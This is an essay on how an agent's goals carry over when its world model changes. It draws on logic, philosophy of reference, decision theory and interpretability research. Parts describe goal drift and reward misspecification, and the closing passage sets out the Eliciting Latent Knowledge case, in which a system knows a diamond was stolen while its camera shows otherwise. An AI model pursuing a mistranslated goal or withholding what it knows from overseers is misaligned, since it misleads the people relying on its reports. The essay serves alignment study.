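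Suppose a rescue agent wants to save as many people as possible and has saved four. If it adopts the many-worlds interpretation and adds up the people in all branches, a quantum coin toss raises its total from four to eight. It could then do better by tossing coins than by rescuing anyone. If it instead uses the branch weights as probabilities over its old states, its score after the toss is ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4, and it has no reason to toss the coin.

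The total across branches is also badly defined. Physicists can divide the quantum state into branches more or less finely, and David Wallace, among others, argues that there is no correct number. Weights avoid this problem because when a branch splits, the weights of its parts add up to the original weight. The ranking of criteria doesn't apply directly here, since neither version of quantum mechanics is a first-order theory. An agent could decide that people in additional branches should count in full, but that would be a new goal.

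### One sentence or infinitely many

Barrett and Halvorson show that Morita and categorical equivalence differ, using two theories that each have infinitely many predicates. Each theory can be pictured as describing an endless row of lamps, numbered from 0. In the first theory, any lamp can be on or off, regardless of the others. In the second, if lamp 0 is on, every other lamp is on too.

A structure of either theory is a complete record of which lamps are on. The first theory allows every record. The second allows only the record in which all the lamps are on and the records in which lamp 0 is off. Both theories have the same infinite number of structures, and each structure's only symmetry is the identity. Any one-to-one matching of their structures is therefore an equivalence of categories.

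Suppose an agent starts with the second theory and has the goal that lamp 0 be on. This goal is true in only one structure, the one with every lamp on. No sentence of the first theory is true in exactly one structure, because a sentence is finite and so mentions only finitely many lamps, leaving the others free to vary. The goal therefore has no translation that is true in exactly one structure, and the two theories are not Morita equivalent.

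The matching of structures can also be perverse. We can match the old record with every lamp on to the new record with every lamp off. In every other old record, lamp 0 is off, so we delete it and renumber the rest. This alone would match two old records to the new record with every lamp off. To avoid that, if deleting lamp 0 leaves exactly the first k lamps on (k ≥ 0), we match the old record to the new record with exactly the first k + 1 on. Every record now has exactly one partner. An agent that used this matching as φ would want a completely dark panel.

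The requirement to preserve predictions would exclude this matching only if someone could observe the lamps, but a requirement of continuity would exclude it either way. *Semantic Metalogic Redux* notes that for theories in propositional logic, such as these two, the maps that come from translations are exactly the continuous ones. Continuity here means that finitely many lamps in the new record are always enough to determine any given lamp in the old one. The perverse matching fails this test because old lamp 0 is on only if every new lamp is off, which nobody could establish by looking at finitely many lamps.

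No other matching would pass this test either, because looking at lamp 0 can be enough to identify a single record in the second theory, while infinitely many records still fit in the first theory however many lamps we look at.

March's criterion, which also compares the structures that break each theory's laws, counts the two theories as different too, because the second rules out some records of the lamps and the first rules out none.

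In the second theory, the agent can achieve its goal by switching on lamp 0. In the first, switching on lamp 0 has no effect on the others, so the agent has to decide whether it wanted lamp 0 on or the whole row. It can't tell from its old model, where "lamp 0 is on" and "every lamp is on" were true in exactly the same structure. If it wanted the whole row and can switch on one lamp a minute, it will never finish.

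This example depends on the infinite number of lamps. With three lamps, the first theory has eight structures and the second has five, so their categories are not equivalent. Barrett and Halvorson suggest that categorical equivalence might imply Morita equivalence for theories with finite vocabularies, but they don't prove it.

### There and back

One way to test a translation between theories is to apply it and then translate back. Some pairs of theories pass a version of this test even though the agent's goal has changed.

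One of Meadows's examples compares two theories of ordered points, which we can treat as moments in time. In the first theory, time has no beginning or end, there is another moment between any two, and there is an endless series of deadlines, numbered from 0. The second theory is the same except that time has a first moment, which is deadline 0.

Each theory interprets the other. To find the second theory inside the first, we ignore every moment before deadline 0. To find the first inside the second, we remove the earliest moment. This also removes deadline 0, so we have to renumber the remaining deadlines, and deadline 1 becomes deadline 0.

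An agent that starts with the first theory and wants to finish a job before deadline 3 will therefore translate its goal into the second theory as "before deadline 4". The translation back doesn't change the numbers, so the goal returns as "before deadline 4". Each further round trip moves the goal one deadline later, and an agent that revised its model back and forth could put off the job indefinitely.

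Comparing structures alone would not reveal this. If there are only countably many moments, the structure that comes back is an exact copy of the original, but the agent's goal concerns a particular deadline, and each deadline in the copy is one place later. Meadows notes that no formula of the first theory can match every moment with its counterpart. The theories are not definitionally equivalent, because if the second theory had to keep all its moments, there would be nowhere to put its first moment without giving time an end or leaving two moments with nothing between them.

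Li gives a pair of theories for which translating a structure from one theory to the other and back produces a copy of it, whatever its size. In everyday terms, the first theory describes an office with infinitely many numbered employees and infinitely many visitors, exactly two of whom are a couple. The second theory has numbered employees and visitors but no word for "couple". The first theory can be interpreted in the second by treating employees 0 and 1 as visitors, labeling them the couple, and renumbering the other employees. An agent's goal of giving the couple a present then comes back as giving employees 0 and 1 a present. Categorical equivalence does detect this difference, because singling out two visitors changes which visitors a symmetry can swap.

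The goal is easier to repair if a formula matches each object with its copy, as bi-interpretability requires. Another of Li's examples resembles two endless streets. Every house on the first street has a house opposite, and the second street is the same except that one house at the start has nothing opposite it. Ignoring one of the two houses at the start of the first street gives the second, and ignoring the unpaired house on the second gives the first. After a round trip from the first street, a goal to paint the house at the start becomes a goal to paint the next one along. But "next one along" is a relation in the theory, so the agent can see that every house has moved by one and undo the shift. Li proves that the two theories are not definitionally equivalent. Giving the unpaired house a partner without ignoring any houses would mean changing the pairs all the way down the street.

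Harvey Friedman and Albert Visser found a pair of theories that is bi-interpretable but not definitionally equivalent, and Meadows describes a version with two kinds of object. The first theory can be pictured as an endless archive of folders that can contain other folders. At least one folder is empty, and for any two folders there is one that holds everything in the first plus the second folder itself. Different folders may have the same contents. The second theory adds contents lists to the folders as separate objects. Each folder has one list, every list belongs to at least one folder, and two lists with the same entries are the same list.

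We construct the lists from the first theory by putting folders with the same contents into one class and treating each class as a list. We translate back by saying that one folder is inside another if it appears on the other's list. A goal that the red folder be inside the blue one becomes "the red folder is on the blue folder's list", and translating back restores the original goal. A goal about a list becomes a goal about the matching class of folders, which a formula identifies.

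This version of the pair is Morita equivalent but cannot be definitionally equivalent, because the second theory has an extra kind of object. The agent still loses very little, and has to be careful only when it counts objects. For example, three empty folders share one empty list, so a goal that there be only one empty thing could be met if the agent counts lists but not if it counts folders.

Friedman and Visser also proved that bi-interpretability implies definitional equivalence when both theories can code finite sequences and each interprets the other without treating several objects as one.

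### Which cases change what the agent does

A translation changes only the wording of a goal if the agent still ranks every plan as before. For an agent that maximises expected utility, this means that the new utilities must equal the old ones, apart from multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant. Most of the cases above can go either way:

| Case | Only the wording changes if the agent | Its choices can change if the agent |
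|---|---|---|
| Marbles and combinations | Counts things with no smaller parts | Counts all things |
| Points and lines | Counts the translated points or lines | Counts all things |
| Branches | Weights each branch | Adds up people across branches |
| Endless row of lamps | Wants lamp 0 itself and can still identify it | Wants the whole row, or matches records arbitrarily |
| Deadlines, and the couple in the office | Keeps a record of what the original goal referred to | Relies on the translation there and back |
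| Two streets | Undoes the shift by one house | Paints the house that the round trip picks out |
| Folders and lists | Translates each kind separately | Counts empty things of either kind |

The strictness of a criterion is a poor predictor of how well an agent's goals carry over. The folders and lists are not definitionally equivalent, yet nearly every goal about them survives. Swapping "hot" and "cold" in a model with three states can satisfy definitional equivalence, but it makes the agent pursue the wrong temperature.

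## Does a goal need equivalence, or only a map from the new model to the old?

An agent usually replaces its world model because the new one predicts better or draws more distinctions. On most of the views above, either improvement makes the two models inequivalent. Almost everyone accepts that equivalent models must make the same predictions, and a model with more distinctions can express things that the old one can't. An agent that required equivalence would therefore be unable to carry over its goal in most of the cases that matter.

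The pulled-back goal needs only a map φ from new states to old ones; it doesn't need a map in the other direction. The egalitarian agent, for example, kept its goal this way when its organisation chart gained ties. This leaves open which one-way relation guarantees a suitable φ and whether the agent should then pursue the pulled-back goal.

### Defining the old terms in the new model

The strictest one-way relation is interpretation. If the new theory interprets the old one, it defines the old theory's terms, and those definitions give φ a value for every new state.

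Philosophers of science call nearly the same relation reduction. Ernest Nagel argued in 1961 that scientists reduce an old theory to a new one by deducing it from the new theory together with *bridge laws*, which connect the two vocabularies. One bridge law identifies light with electromagnetic waves. As *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) explains, Nagel also wanted the definitions in these laws to be reasonably short and conceptually unified, because a reduction should explain the old theory. An agent could apply a definition with a million separate cases, but its designers would struggle to check it.

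New theories often correct old ones, so the old axioms don't strictly follow from the new ones. According to Galileo's law, bodies near the ground fall with constant acceleration, but in Newton's theory the acceleration increases slightly as they fall. Nagel counted this as a reduction too, because Galileo's law closely approximates what follows from Newton's theory.

The correction means that some states in the new model have no exact counterpart in the old one. Suppose an agent wants a laboratory where bodies fall at no less than 9.81 metres per second squared. In its new model, the acceleration at the top of a 100-metre tower is about 0.003% lower than at the bottom, so there is no single number to put into the old goal. The agent could use the average or the value at the bottom. The old goal doesn't specify which, though the choice will hardly ever matter here.

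*Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* recommends the philosopher David Lewis's way of deriving bridge laws. The old theory describes a state by its role. For example, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that makes people cry out. Scientists then discover which state plays that role, perhaps the firing of certain nerve fibres, and conclude that pain is the firing of those fibres. An agent that wants to prevent pain could carry over its goal this way, but the bridge law holds for only one kind of animal. Pain in a mollusc may be a very different physical state, so an agent that applied the human bridge law to molluscs might conclude that they never feel pain. Its φ therefore needs a separate rule for each kind of animal.

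### Supervenience

Supervenience, a weaker relation than equivalence, is enough for the map φ to exist. Facts of one kind *supervene* on facts of another kind if two situations can't differ in the first without differing in the second. Many philosophers think that mental facts supervene on physical ones, for example. A φ that gives one definite old state for each new state can be right in every case only if the old facts supervene on the new ones. Otherwise, two situations could share a new state but differ in their old states, and φ would be wrong about one of them. Supervenience fails in this way for a goal of absolute rest when the agent's new model contains no standard of rest.

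Supervenience appeals to philosophers who think the mind depends on the brain but doubt that anyone could define "hope" in terms of neurons. In first-order logic, however, supervenience and definability coincide. Evert Beth proved in 1953 that if a theory guarantees that the facts in one vocabulary fix where a further word applies, it also implies an explicit definition of that word in that vocabulary. Van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, extends this to maps between structures with different vocabularies. If the map takes objects onto objects, can be described in first-order terms, and the new structure fixes where the old words apply, then each old word has an explicit definition in the new vocabulary. So an agent with a φ of this kind can also translate its goal as a sentence.

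Beth's theorem applies only when the theory itself guarantees the dependence. If an alarm sounds exactly when every lamp in an endless row is on, the alarm supervenes on the lamps. But no finite sentence about the lamps defines "the alarm is sounding", and no first-order theory of individual lamps can express the rule that connects them. *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011) treats supervenience as a kind of reduction that allows infinitely long definitions like the one needed here.

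In *Supervenience, Reduction, and Translation* (2019, online 2022), Dewar starts from Christian List's argument that supervenience is possible without reduction, then shows that supervenience can imply reduction if it meets extra conditions. For theories in propositional logic, these conditions are topological, like the continuity test that ruled out the perverse matching of lamps. The alarm also fails that test, because an agent could never finish checking that every lamp is on.

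Even a finite definition may be useless in practice because, as van Benthem notes, it can be too unwieldy for a limited agent to grasp. A weaker, local form of supervenience, which compares objects only within a single situation, may also leave several definitions open. Suppose an agent knows only that red tags mark either all and only the fragile crates or all and only the sturdy ones. In any one warehouse, the contents and the local convention fix which crates have tags. But if the agent wants the red-tagged crates on top, it can't restate this as a goal about fragile crates until it learns the convention.

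So the map φ can exist even when the two models aren't equivalent, and sometimes even when the agent has no usable definition of it. It is harder to tell whether the pulled-back goal is the right one, especially where several states in the new model correspond to a single state in the old one.

### When jade turns out to be two minerals

Suppose an agent values a piece of jade at 10. It then learns that the word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and estimates that the piece is jadeite with probability 0.7 and nephrite with probability 0.3. Since φ maps both minerals to "jade", each is worth 10 under the pulled-back goal.

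Richard Jeffrey's decision theory allows other answers. In that theory, the value of a broad outcome is the average of the values of the narrower outcomes it covers, weighted by their probabilities:

0.7·U(jadeite) + 0.3·U(nephrite) = U(jade) = 10.

A value of 10 for both jadeite and nephrite satisfies this equation. So do 13 for jadeite and 3 for nephrite, since 9.1 + 0.9 = 10. Either way, an unidentified piece is worth 10, so we can't tell from the agent's past choices which pair is right.

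The two pairs of values lead to different choices once someone can identify the minerals. Suppose a seller wants 9 for an unidentified piece. With values of 10 and 10, the agent gains 1 by buying it and has no reason to pay for a test. With values of 13 and 3, it also gains 1 on average without a test. But if it tests the piece and buys only jadeite, it gains 4 with probability 0.7, or 2.8 on average, so it would pay up to 1.8 for the test.

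The main advantage of keeping the old indifference is that the agent doesn't need another source of values. Every refinement adds distinctions, and most are as irrelevant as the day of the week a miner dug up the jade. An agent that reconsidered its goal each time would need such a source, and any fault in it could gradually change the goal into something else.

But the agent had never compared jadeite and nephrite, because its old model didn't distinguish them, so its old goal didn't include indifference between the two. Valuing both at 10 is therefore a new judgement, just as valuing them at 13 and 3 would be.

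If the agent wanted jade to sell, it can look up the price of each mineral and calculate new values without changing its final goal. If it wanted jade to carve, it can compare how well the two minerals carve. The old goal fails to determine how to value them only if the agent wanted jade for its own sake. De Blanc raises a similar problem at the end of his paper, where he notes that designers might specify utilities for only some of a model's states. The agent would then have to generalise to the rest, but he doesn't say how.

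Keeping the old indifference seems the better default when nobody has a reason to care about the new distinction, but it is a poor one when the agent can easily ask its designers and a mistake would be serious. If the designers actually value jadeite at 13 and nephrite at 3, an agent that values both at 10 will pay 9 for a piece it knows to be nephrite, and lose 6 each time.

### Becoming aware of new possibilities

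Jeffrey's equation requires probabilities for jadeite and nephrite, which an agent that had never heard of them did not have. Decision theorists call this *unawareness*. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010, in print 2013) proposes a rule for how beliefs should change when an agent becomes aware of something new.

They build states out of acts and consequences. A state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. The agent's awareness can then grow in two ways:

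- *Expansion.* The agent discovers a new consequence, as Europeans did when syphilis arrived after Columbus's voyages. With three consequences there are 3² = 9 states, the old four and five new ones.
- *Refinement.* The agent discovers a new act, such as recording sound. With three acts there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits into two.

Karni and Vierø give each case its own axiom and theorem. In an expansion, the old states keep the same probabilities relative to one another. For example, if the four old states had probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the new states together get 0.2, then the old ones fall to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. The theory doesn't determine how much probability the new states get. In a refinement, the ratios hold between the total probabilities of the pairs that replace the old states. The name "reverse Bayesianism" comes from ordinary Bayesian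 learning, in which an agent rules out some states and shares their probability among the rest in proportion. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that also rule out some old states.

A further axiom of this theory requires the agent to rank lotteries over familiar consequences as it did before. Familiar consequences therefore keep their utilities in both cases, but a newly discovered consequence can have any utility.

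The axiom doesn't settle the case of jade, because it covers only consequences that appear in both the old and the new model. If the agent replaces the consequence "get jade" with "get jadeite" and "get nephrite", none of the three appears in both. Karni and Vierø's refinements split states but not consequences, so their theorem does not apply when the thing the agent values splits.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that even the rule for probabilities fails in general, because a new possibility can be evidence about old ones. In one of their examples, an expansion, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after promising to work late, and conclude they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. You hadn't thought of that, and it makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship.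 Similarly, Einstein's special relativity changed how likely physicists thought it was that everyone would measure the same speed of light.

Their example of a refinement is a cinema that may be showing a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that the film's language might be easy or hard. The owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. Suppose you originally thought the two genres equally likely. You now give easy language a probability of 0.8, and a thriller a probability of 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. The probability of a thriller rises to 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Reverse Bayesianism would keep it at 0.5.

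A defender could say that in such cases your awareness first grows while the ratios stay fixed, and then you learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing would explain this spontaneous learning. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to similar counterexamples from Anna Mahtani by dividing the process differently, so that the agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the revised set. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second.

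In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's ends as given and say little about them. But by Jeffrey's equation, a change in probabilities also changes the value of any broad outcome. Suppose an agent values jadeite at 13, nephrite at 3 and any unidentified piece of jade at 10. It then realises that a cheap shop is more likely to sell nephrite. If the probability of jadeite there is only 0.4, an unidentified piece from the shop is worth (0.4 × 13) + (0.6 × 3) = 7. The agent wants the same things as before, but if it still values the piece at 10, it will overpay by up to 3.

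The pulled-back goal has the same weakness in the cinema example. You started thinking about difficult language because you would enjoy a difficult film less, and a φ that ignores the language level loses that difference. An agent can safely keep utilities fixed for outcomes that are specific enough to include everything it cares about, but the utilities of broader outcomes have to change with its beliefs.

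### Goals inferred from behaviour

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its old utility function. Designers sometimes infer one from behaviour instead, for example by watching a person do a task and looking for a reward that explains their choices. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and some that are interchangeable in the old world model lead to different choices in the new one.

One source of such rewards is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Give every state s a number G(s), and add to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

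G(s′) − G(s).

(If later rewards count for less, G(s′) is multiplied by the discount factor.) Over a whole trip, the added G values cancel except for the first and last, so the total for every trip between the same two places changes by the same amount, and the ranking of plans stays the same.

Suppose a robot starts at a fork in a corridor. The left turn leads to the kitchen and the right turn to the cellar, and both routes end at a charging dock. The robot should get 10 points for serving food, which it does as it leaves the kitchen. Let G be 20 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. The robot then gains 20 points when it enters the kitchen and loses 20 when it leaves, so a trip through the kitchen is still worth 10.

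In the old model, entering the kitchen and turning left at the fork always go together. An observer could therefore attach the bonus to the turn instead and explain the behaviour equally well. But suppose a builder swaps the two passages:

| Trip | Intended goal | Bonus for entering the kitchen | Bonus for turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before:** left, to the kitchen | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Before:** right, to the cellar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
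| **After:** left, to the cellar | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **After:** right, to the kitchen | 10 | 10 | −10 |

With the bonus on the turn, the robot now goes to the cellar. No amount of watching before the change could have revealed the mistake, because all three rewards gave every trip the same score. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards various kinds of data fail to distinguish, and when this ambiguity affects what an agent does next.

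A perfect φ would not help this robot. The fork, the kitchen and the cellar all still exist, and φ would map each to itself. The problem is the old utility function, which rewarded an action that used to lead to the right place. An observer who also watched someone use the corridor after the swap could rule out the bonus for turning left, since that person would turn right. So designers who expect an agent's model of cause and effect to change should infer its goal from behaviour in several environments that work differently.

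### When the new model has nothing to match

Some goals are about things that turn out not to exist. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* calls these *warrantless goals* and gives the example of a system told to find someone's sister when that person has no sister. The sentence "the sister has been found" translates easily into the new model, where it is always false. The pulled-back goal therefore gives every state the same utility, and the agent has no reason to prefer one plan to another.

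The agent may not stop, though. Suppose it gives the new model a probability of 99% and the old one 1%. If the new model is right, all plans are equally good, so the agent's choices depend only on the old model, and it searches for the sister as if it were certain that she existed. Similarly, a believer who had nearly lost faith, but whose only goal was to please God, would keep praying.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, proposes a more permissive default called *rescuing the utility function*. He holds that a discovery about what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value, just as a new theory of astronomy still has to account for the sunrise. In the eighteenth century, many scientists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who believed this and valued a warm house had no reason to stop heating it after learning that caloric doesn't exist.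 Molecular motion does nearly everything that caloric was supposed to do, so the goal can refer to that motion instead.

This works for heat because something in the new theory plays the old role, but nothing plays the role of a witch. A magistrate who wanted to protect the village from witches, and stopped believing in them, would have to go back to the reasons for that goal, such as keeping children and cattle healthy. The Tartu thesis has a similar example of a Christian who helps the poor because the Bible commands it, loses her faith, and keeps helping them out of common decency. An agent can do this only if it has other values to fall back on, which an agent whose whole utility function is about witches does not.

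Many cases lie between heat and witches. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, calls it *model splintering* when concepts or rewards that were clear in one model become ambiguous in another. De Blanc's temperature agent, with its two rules for temperature, is an example. Armstrong's approach is for the agent to detect the ambiguity, and then to act cautiously or ask for guidance. This seems wiser than relying on a single φ, but an agent that has kept only one of the two rules won't detect any ambiguity.

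### Whether concern for survival should change

De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. Wei Dai took up the suggestion in a 2012 essay on ontological crises in humans, but doubted that people have a reliable method for doing this. Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around a house. When a prankster replaces the robot's model of everyday objects with particle physics, its utility function no longer works and it crashes. People who learn physics keep functioning, but Dai thinks some old puzzles, including what it means to be selfish, may be unresolved crises of the same kind.

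Selfishness is a good test because philosophers have debated in detail what should happen to it. Most people care specially about their own future. Many also believe that being the same person over time is a deep further fact, beyond any continuity of body and mind. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that there is no such fact. If he is right, a person's old goal "that I survive" seemed to be partly about something that doesn't exist.

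Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined that surgeons transplant the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies, and both patients wake up with the original person's memories and character. The original person can't be identical to both, since they are two different people. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, we would say the person had survived, and the survival of both halves can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit thought we should care instead about psychological continuity, which the original person has with both patients.

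Mark Johnston replied in *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* (1997) that ordinary concern for oneself never depended on a belief in a deep further fact, so losing that belief is no reason to give up the concern. He also objected to the principle that if one fact consists in others, only those others can matter. Everything people care about consists in facts about particles, and no one cares about those for their own sake, so the principle would imply that nothing matters. Johnston argued instead that the particles matter because they make up a person who matters. The pulled-back goal works the same way, since a new state gets its value from the old state that φ assigns to it.

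Parfit answered that his argument was not about particles. He applied the principle only where the higher-level fact is just a matter of how we describe the lower-level facts, as he thought was true of personal identity.

Johnston seems right about ordinary life, where identity and psychological continuity nearly always go together, so a person who changes their mind about what persons are can keep making the same plans. The divided brain is like the jade case because the person never had to choose between identity and continuity before, so we can't infer from their earlier concern which one mattered to them. Johnston allowed that someone facing division might reasonably extend their concern to both of the resulting people, without giving up the importance of identity elsewhere. Two people might have looked after their health in the same way until then, but the one who cares only about identity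 would give up almost anything to avoid the operation, while the one who cares about continuity might give up nothing.

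## Is there only one right translation?

A proof that two world models are equivalent shows that at least one flawless translation exists between them. There may be several, and two of them can give the agent opposite goals.

### Models with a symmetry

Mirroring a row of cells can reverse an agent's goal, and sensors don't always rule the mirror image out. Suppose a robot knows a corridor of five cells. It can move left or right, and its only sensor tells it whether it is touching an end wall. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then gets new motors, with signals called a and b, and learns a new model of the corridor from scratch. Two translations from the new model to the old one fit:

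| | Translation 1 | Translation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **New cells 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 become old cells** | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| **Signals a and b become** | left and right | right and left |
| **The robot goes to new cell** | 5 | 1 |

Both translations match every sensor reading and every movement, and neither loses anything when the robot translates back, but one sends the robot to the wrong end.

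This happens whenever a model has a symmetry. If φ is a flawless translation and σ is a symmetry of the old model, then σ∘φ is flawless too. Any two flawless one-to-one translations differ by a symmetry in this way, so there are exactly as many such translations as symmetries. They all give the same pulled-back goal only if the symmetries leave every state's utility unchanged.

A model with n interchangeable objects has n! symmetries of this kind. With five identical cups there are 5! = 120 matchings, and only 24 of them match cup 3 with the cup the agent meant. Giving all 120 equal weight and averaging doesn't recover the original goal. "Cup 3 is full" becomes a fifth of a point for every full cup, so the agent fills all five. Similarly, a robot that averaged its two translations would value both ends of the corridor equally.

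Symmetry also makes de Blanc's condition that φ ignore labels conflict with the condition that it be an isomorphism if the models are isomorphic. In the robot's corridor, a rule that ignores labels has to treat the two ends alike, so it can't send them to different old cells, which an isomorphism has to do. De Blanc's own corridor avoids the conflict because the agent there can see which end it is at. Without that sensor, de Blanc's program would choose an end by chance, because it starts from random maps.

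### Newman, Putnam and Lewis

Models without symmetries have a similar problem if a translation may use any relation at all. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations between things and not what the things or relations are in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing except how many things there are. To a logician, a relation is just a list of which things are related to which, and given enough things, we can always write a list with the required pattern.

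Suppose an agent's old model ranks three rooms by temperature, and the agent searches its new model for three things with a relation of the same structure. Three pens in a drawer fit this description, because we can put the pens in some order and call that order "warmer than". The agent could then end up arranging pens instead of heating rooms.

Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), applies the same reasoning to a whole language. Take any rearrangement π of all the objects in the world. Let each name refer to π of the object it used to refer to, and let each predicate apply to π of the things it used to apply to. Then

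"a is F" is true on the new reading exactly when π(a) is in π(F), which is exactly when a is in F.

The same holds for longer sentences, so every sentence keeps its truth value even though its words may refer to different things. In Putnam's example, "cat" now refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, but "a cat is on a mat" is still true in exactly the same possible situations.

That particular result would not change the agent's behavior. If its goal is a sentence that is true in the same situations as before, every situation keeps its utility. Readings that agree only in the situations the agent has already met are more dangerous. For instance, in a variant of Nelson Goodman's example, "warm" might mean warm until midnight tonight and cold afterwards. No past observation excludes this reading, but an agent that adopts it will open the windows tomorrow to make the room cold.

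An obvious reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted too. Lewis objected in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the causal connection itself fixes the reference, whatever sentences about causes mean. But he preferred a different solution, in which some properties are more natural than others and a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits how people use it. On this view, physics discovers the most natural properties, such as mass and charge, and any other property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of those has to be.

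Lewis's proposal handles the pens and the change at midnight well. It doesn't help the robot, because the two ends of a corridor are equally natural. It is also less reliable for goals about things like fair prices, because defining them in terms of mass and charge would take an enormous definition, and some simpler property that nobody cares about might fit most of the same cases.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

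Researchers who study neural networks face Newman's problem in practice. To find out which algorithm a network uses, they look for a causal abstraction, a simpler model that matches the network under interventions. They run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of outputs that match the prediction is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Since a network may spread one concept over many neurons, they first apply an invertible map to its internal state and then replace part of the mapped state.

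Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be anything, it can match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite pieces of text are.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different states, so the network never loses information about its input.
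- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely keep different inputs apart before training, if we ignore rounding. The map can't relabel inputs or outputs, so only the steps in between are open to interpretation. Roughly, the theorem holds because each layer's state identifies the input. A complicated enough map can recover the input from that state, compute the algorithm's steps itself, and output a state that leads to the required result, almost regardless of how the network does the task.

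The theorem shows that such a map exists, and the experiments test whether ordinary training can find one. In one task, a small network sees four items and decides whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. With linear maps, an algorithm that checks the two pairs separately fitted the third layer much less well than the earlier ones. With more flexible maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, and the fit was over 80% accurate even for a network with random weights. A different algorithm, which copies the first item and does the rest in one step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggest that the flexible map was too small to fit this algorithm.

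In the other main experiment, a language model has to work out who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only those with at least 160 million learned the task. Yet flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model.

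If an agent's new world model is a neural network, a perfect match for its old concept of a diamond is weak evidence that the network represents diamonds, because the agent might find the same match in random weights if it uses a flexible enough map.

Testing on new cases does expose these maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) bases its reply on whether a map works in new cases. It accepts the theorem and compares it to older arguments by Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects carry out any computation. It also accepts that an arbitrary map gives real control over a network, and grants that the network implements the algorithm. But a good explanation should predict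 what happens with new inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by checking each pair for sameness, we expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. A map that only memorises its training cases gives us no basis for such a prediction.

An agent also needs φ to work in new cases, because its plans lead to states it hasn't met. Success there is still a matter of degree, since no test covers every state the agent might bring about.

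### Restricting the maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests another restriction, which is to take the candidates from established rules of grammar and sound. Restricting the options doesn't guarantee that only one translation will remain. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that two causal models can have several maps between them, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't show where the detailed model represents each concept.

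Linear maps can also find features that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. The model also records whether the subject is a man or a woman, which has no bearing on the verb. A linear map can connect the two by reading the gender and pushing the model's state in the direction that changes the verb. Under intervention, the verb then follows the gender, as predicted by the false theory that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

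Researchers found such a feature in a language model with a billion parameters, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Pure rotations worked less consistently, though a theorem shows that they can also give misleading results under stricter conditions.

Two-digit addition is a less contrived case. In Llama 3.1 8B, researchers used the same kind of map to find a variable for carrying the one, which an earlier benchmark had treated as a plausible part of how models add. But when they deleted the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model adds without the variable.

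Deletion is a useful extra test for an agent as well. If φ maps "diamond" to a part of the new model that can be deleted without changing the model's predictions about diamonds, that part probably represents something else.

### What a system knows and what a person would believe

Translations can also differ only in cases that people can't check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each plan, and people judge the predicted videos. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The system has to take the theft into account to predict the video, so in some sense it contains the information that the diamond is gone. The designers therefore want to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the system that answers questions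 such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

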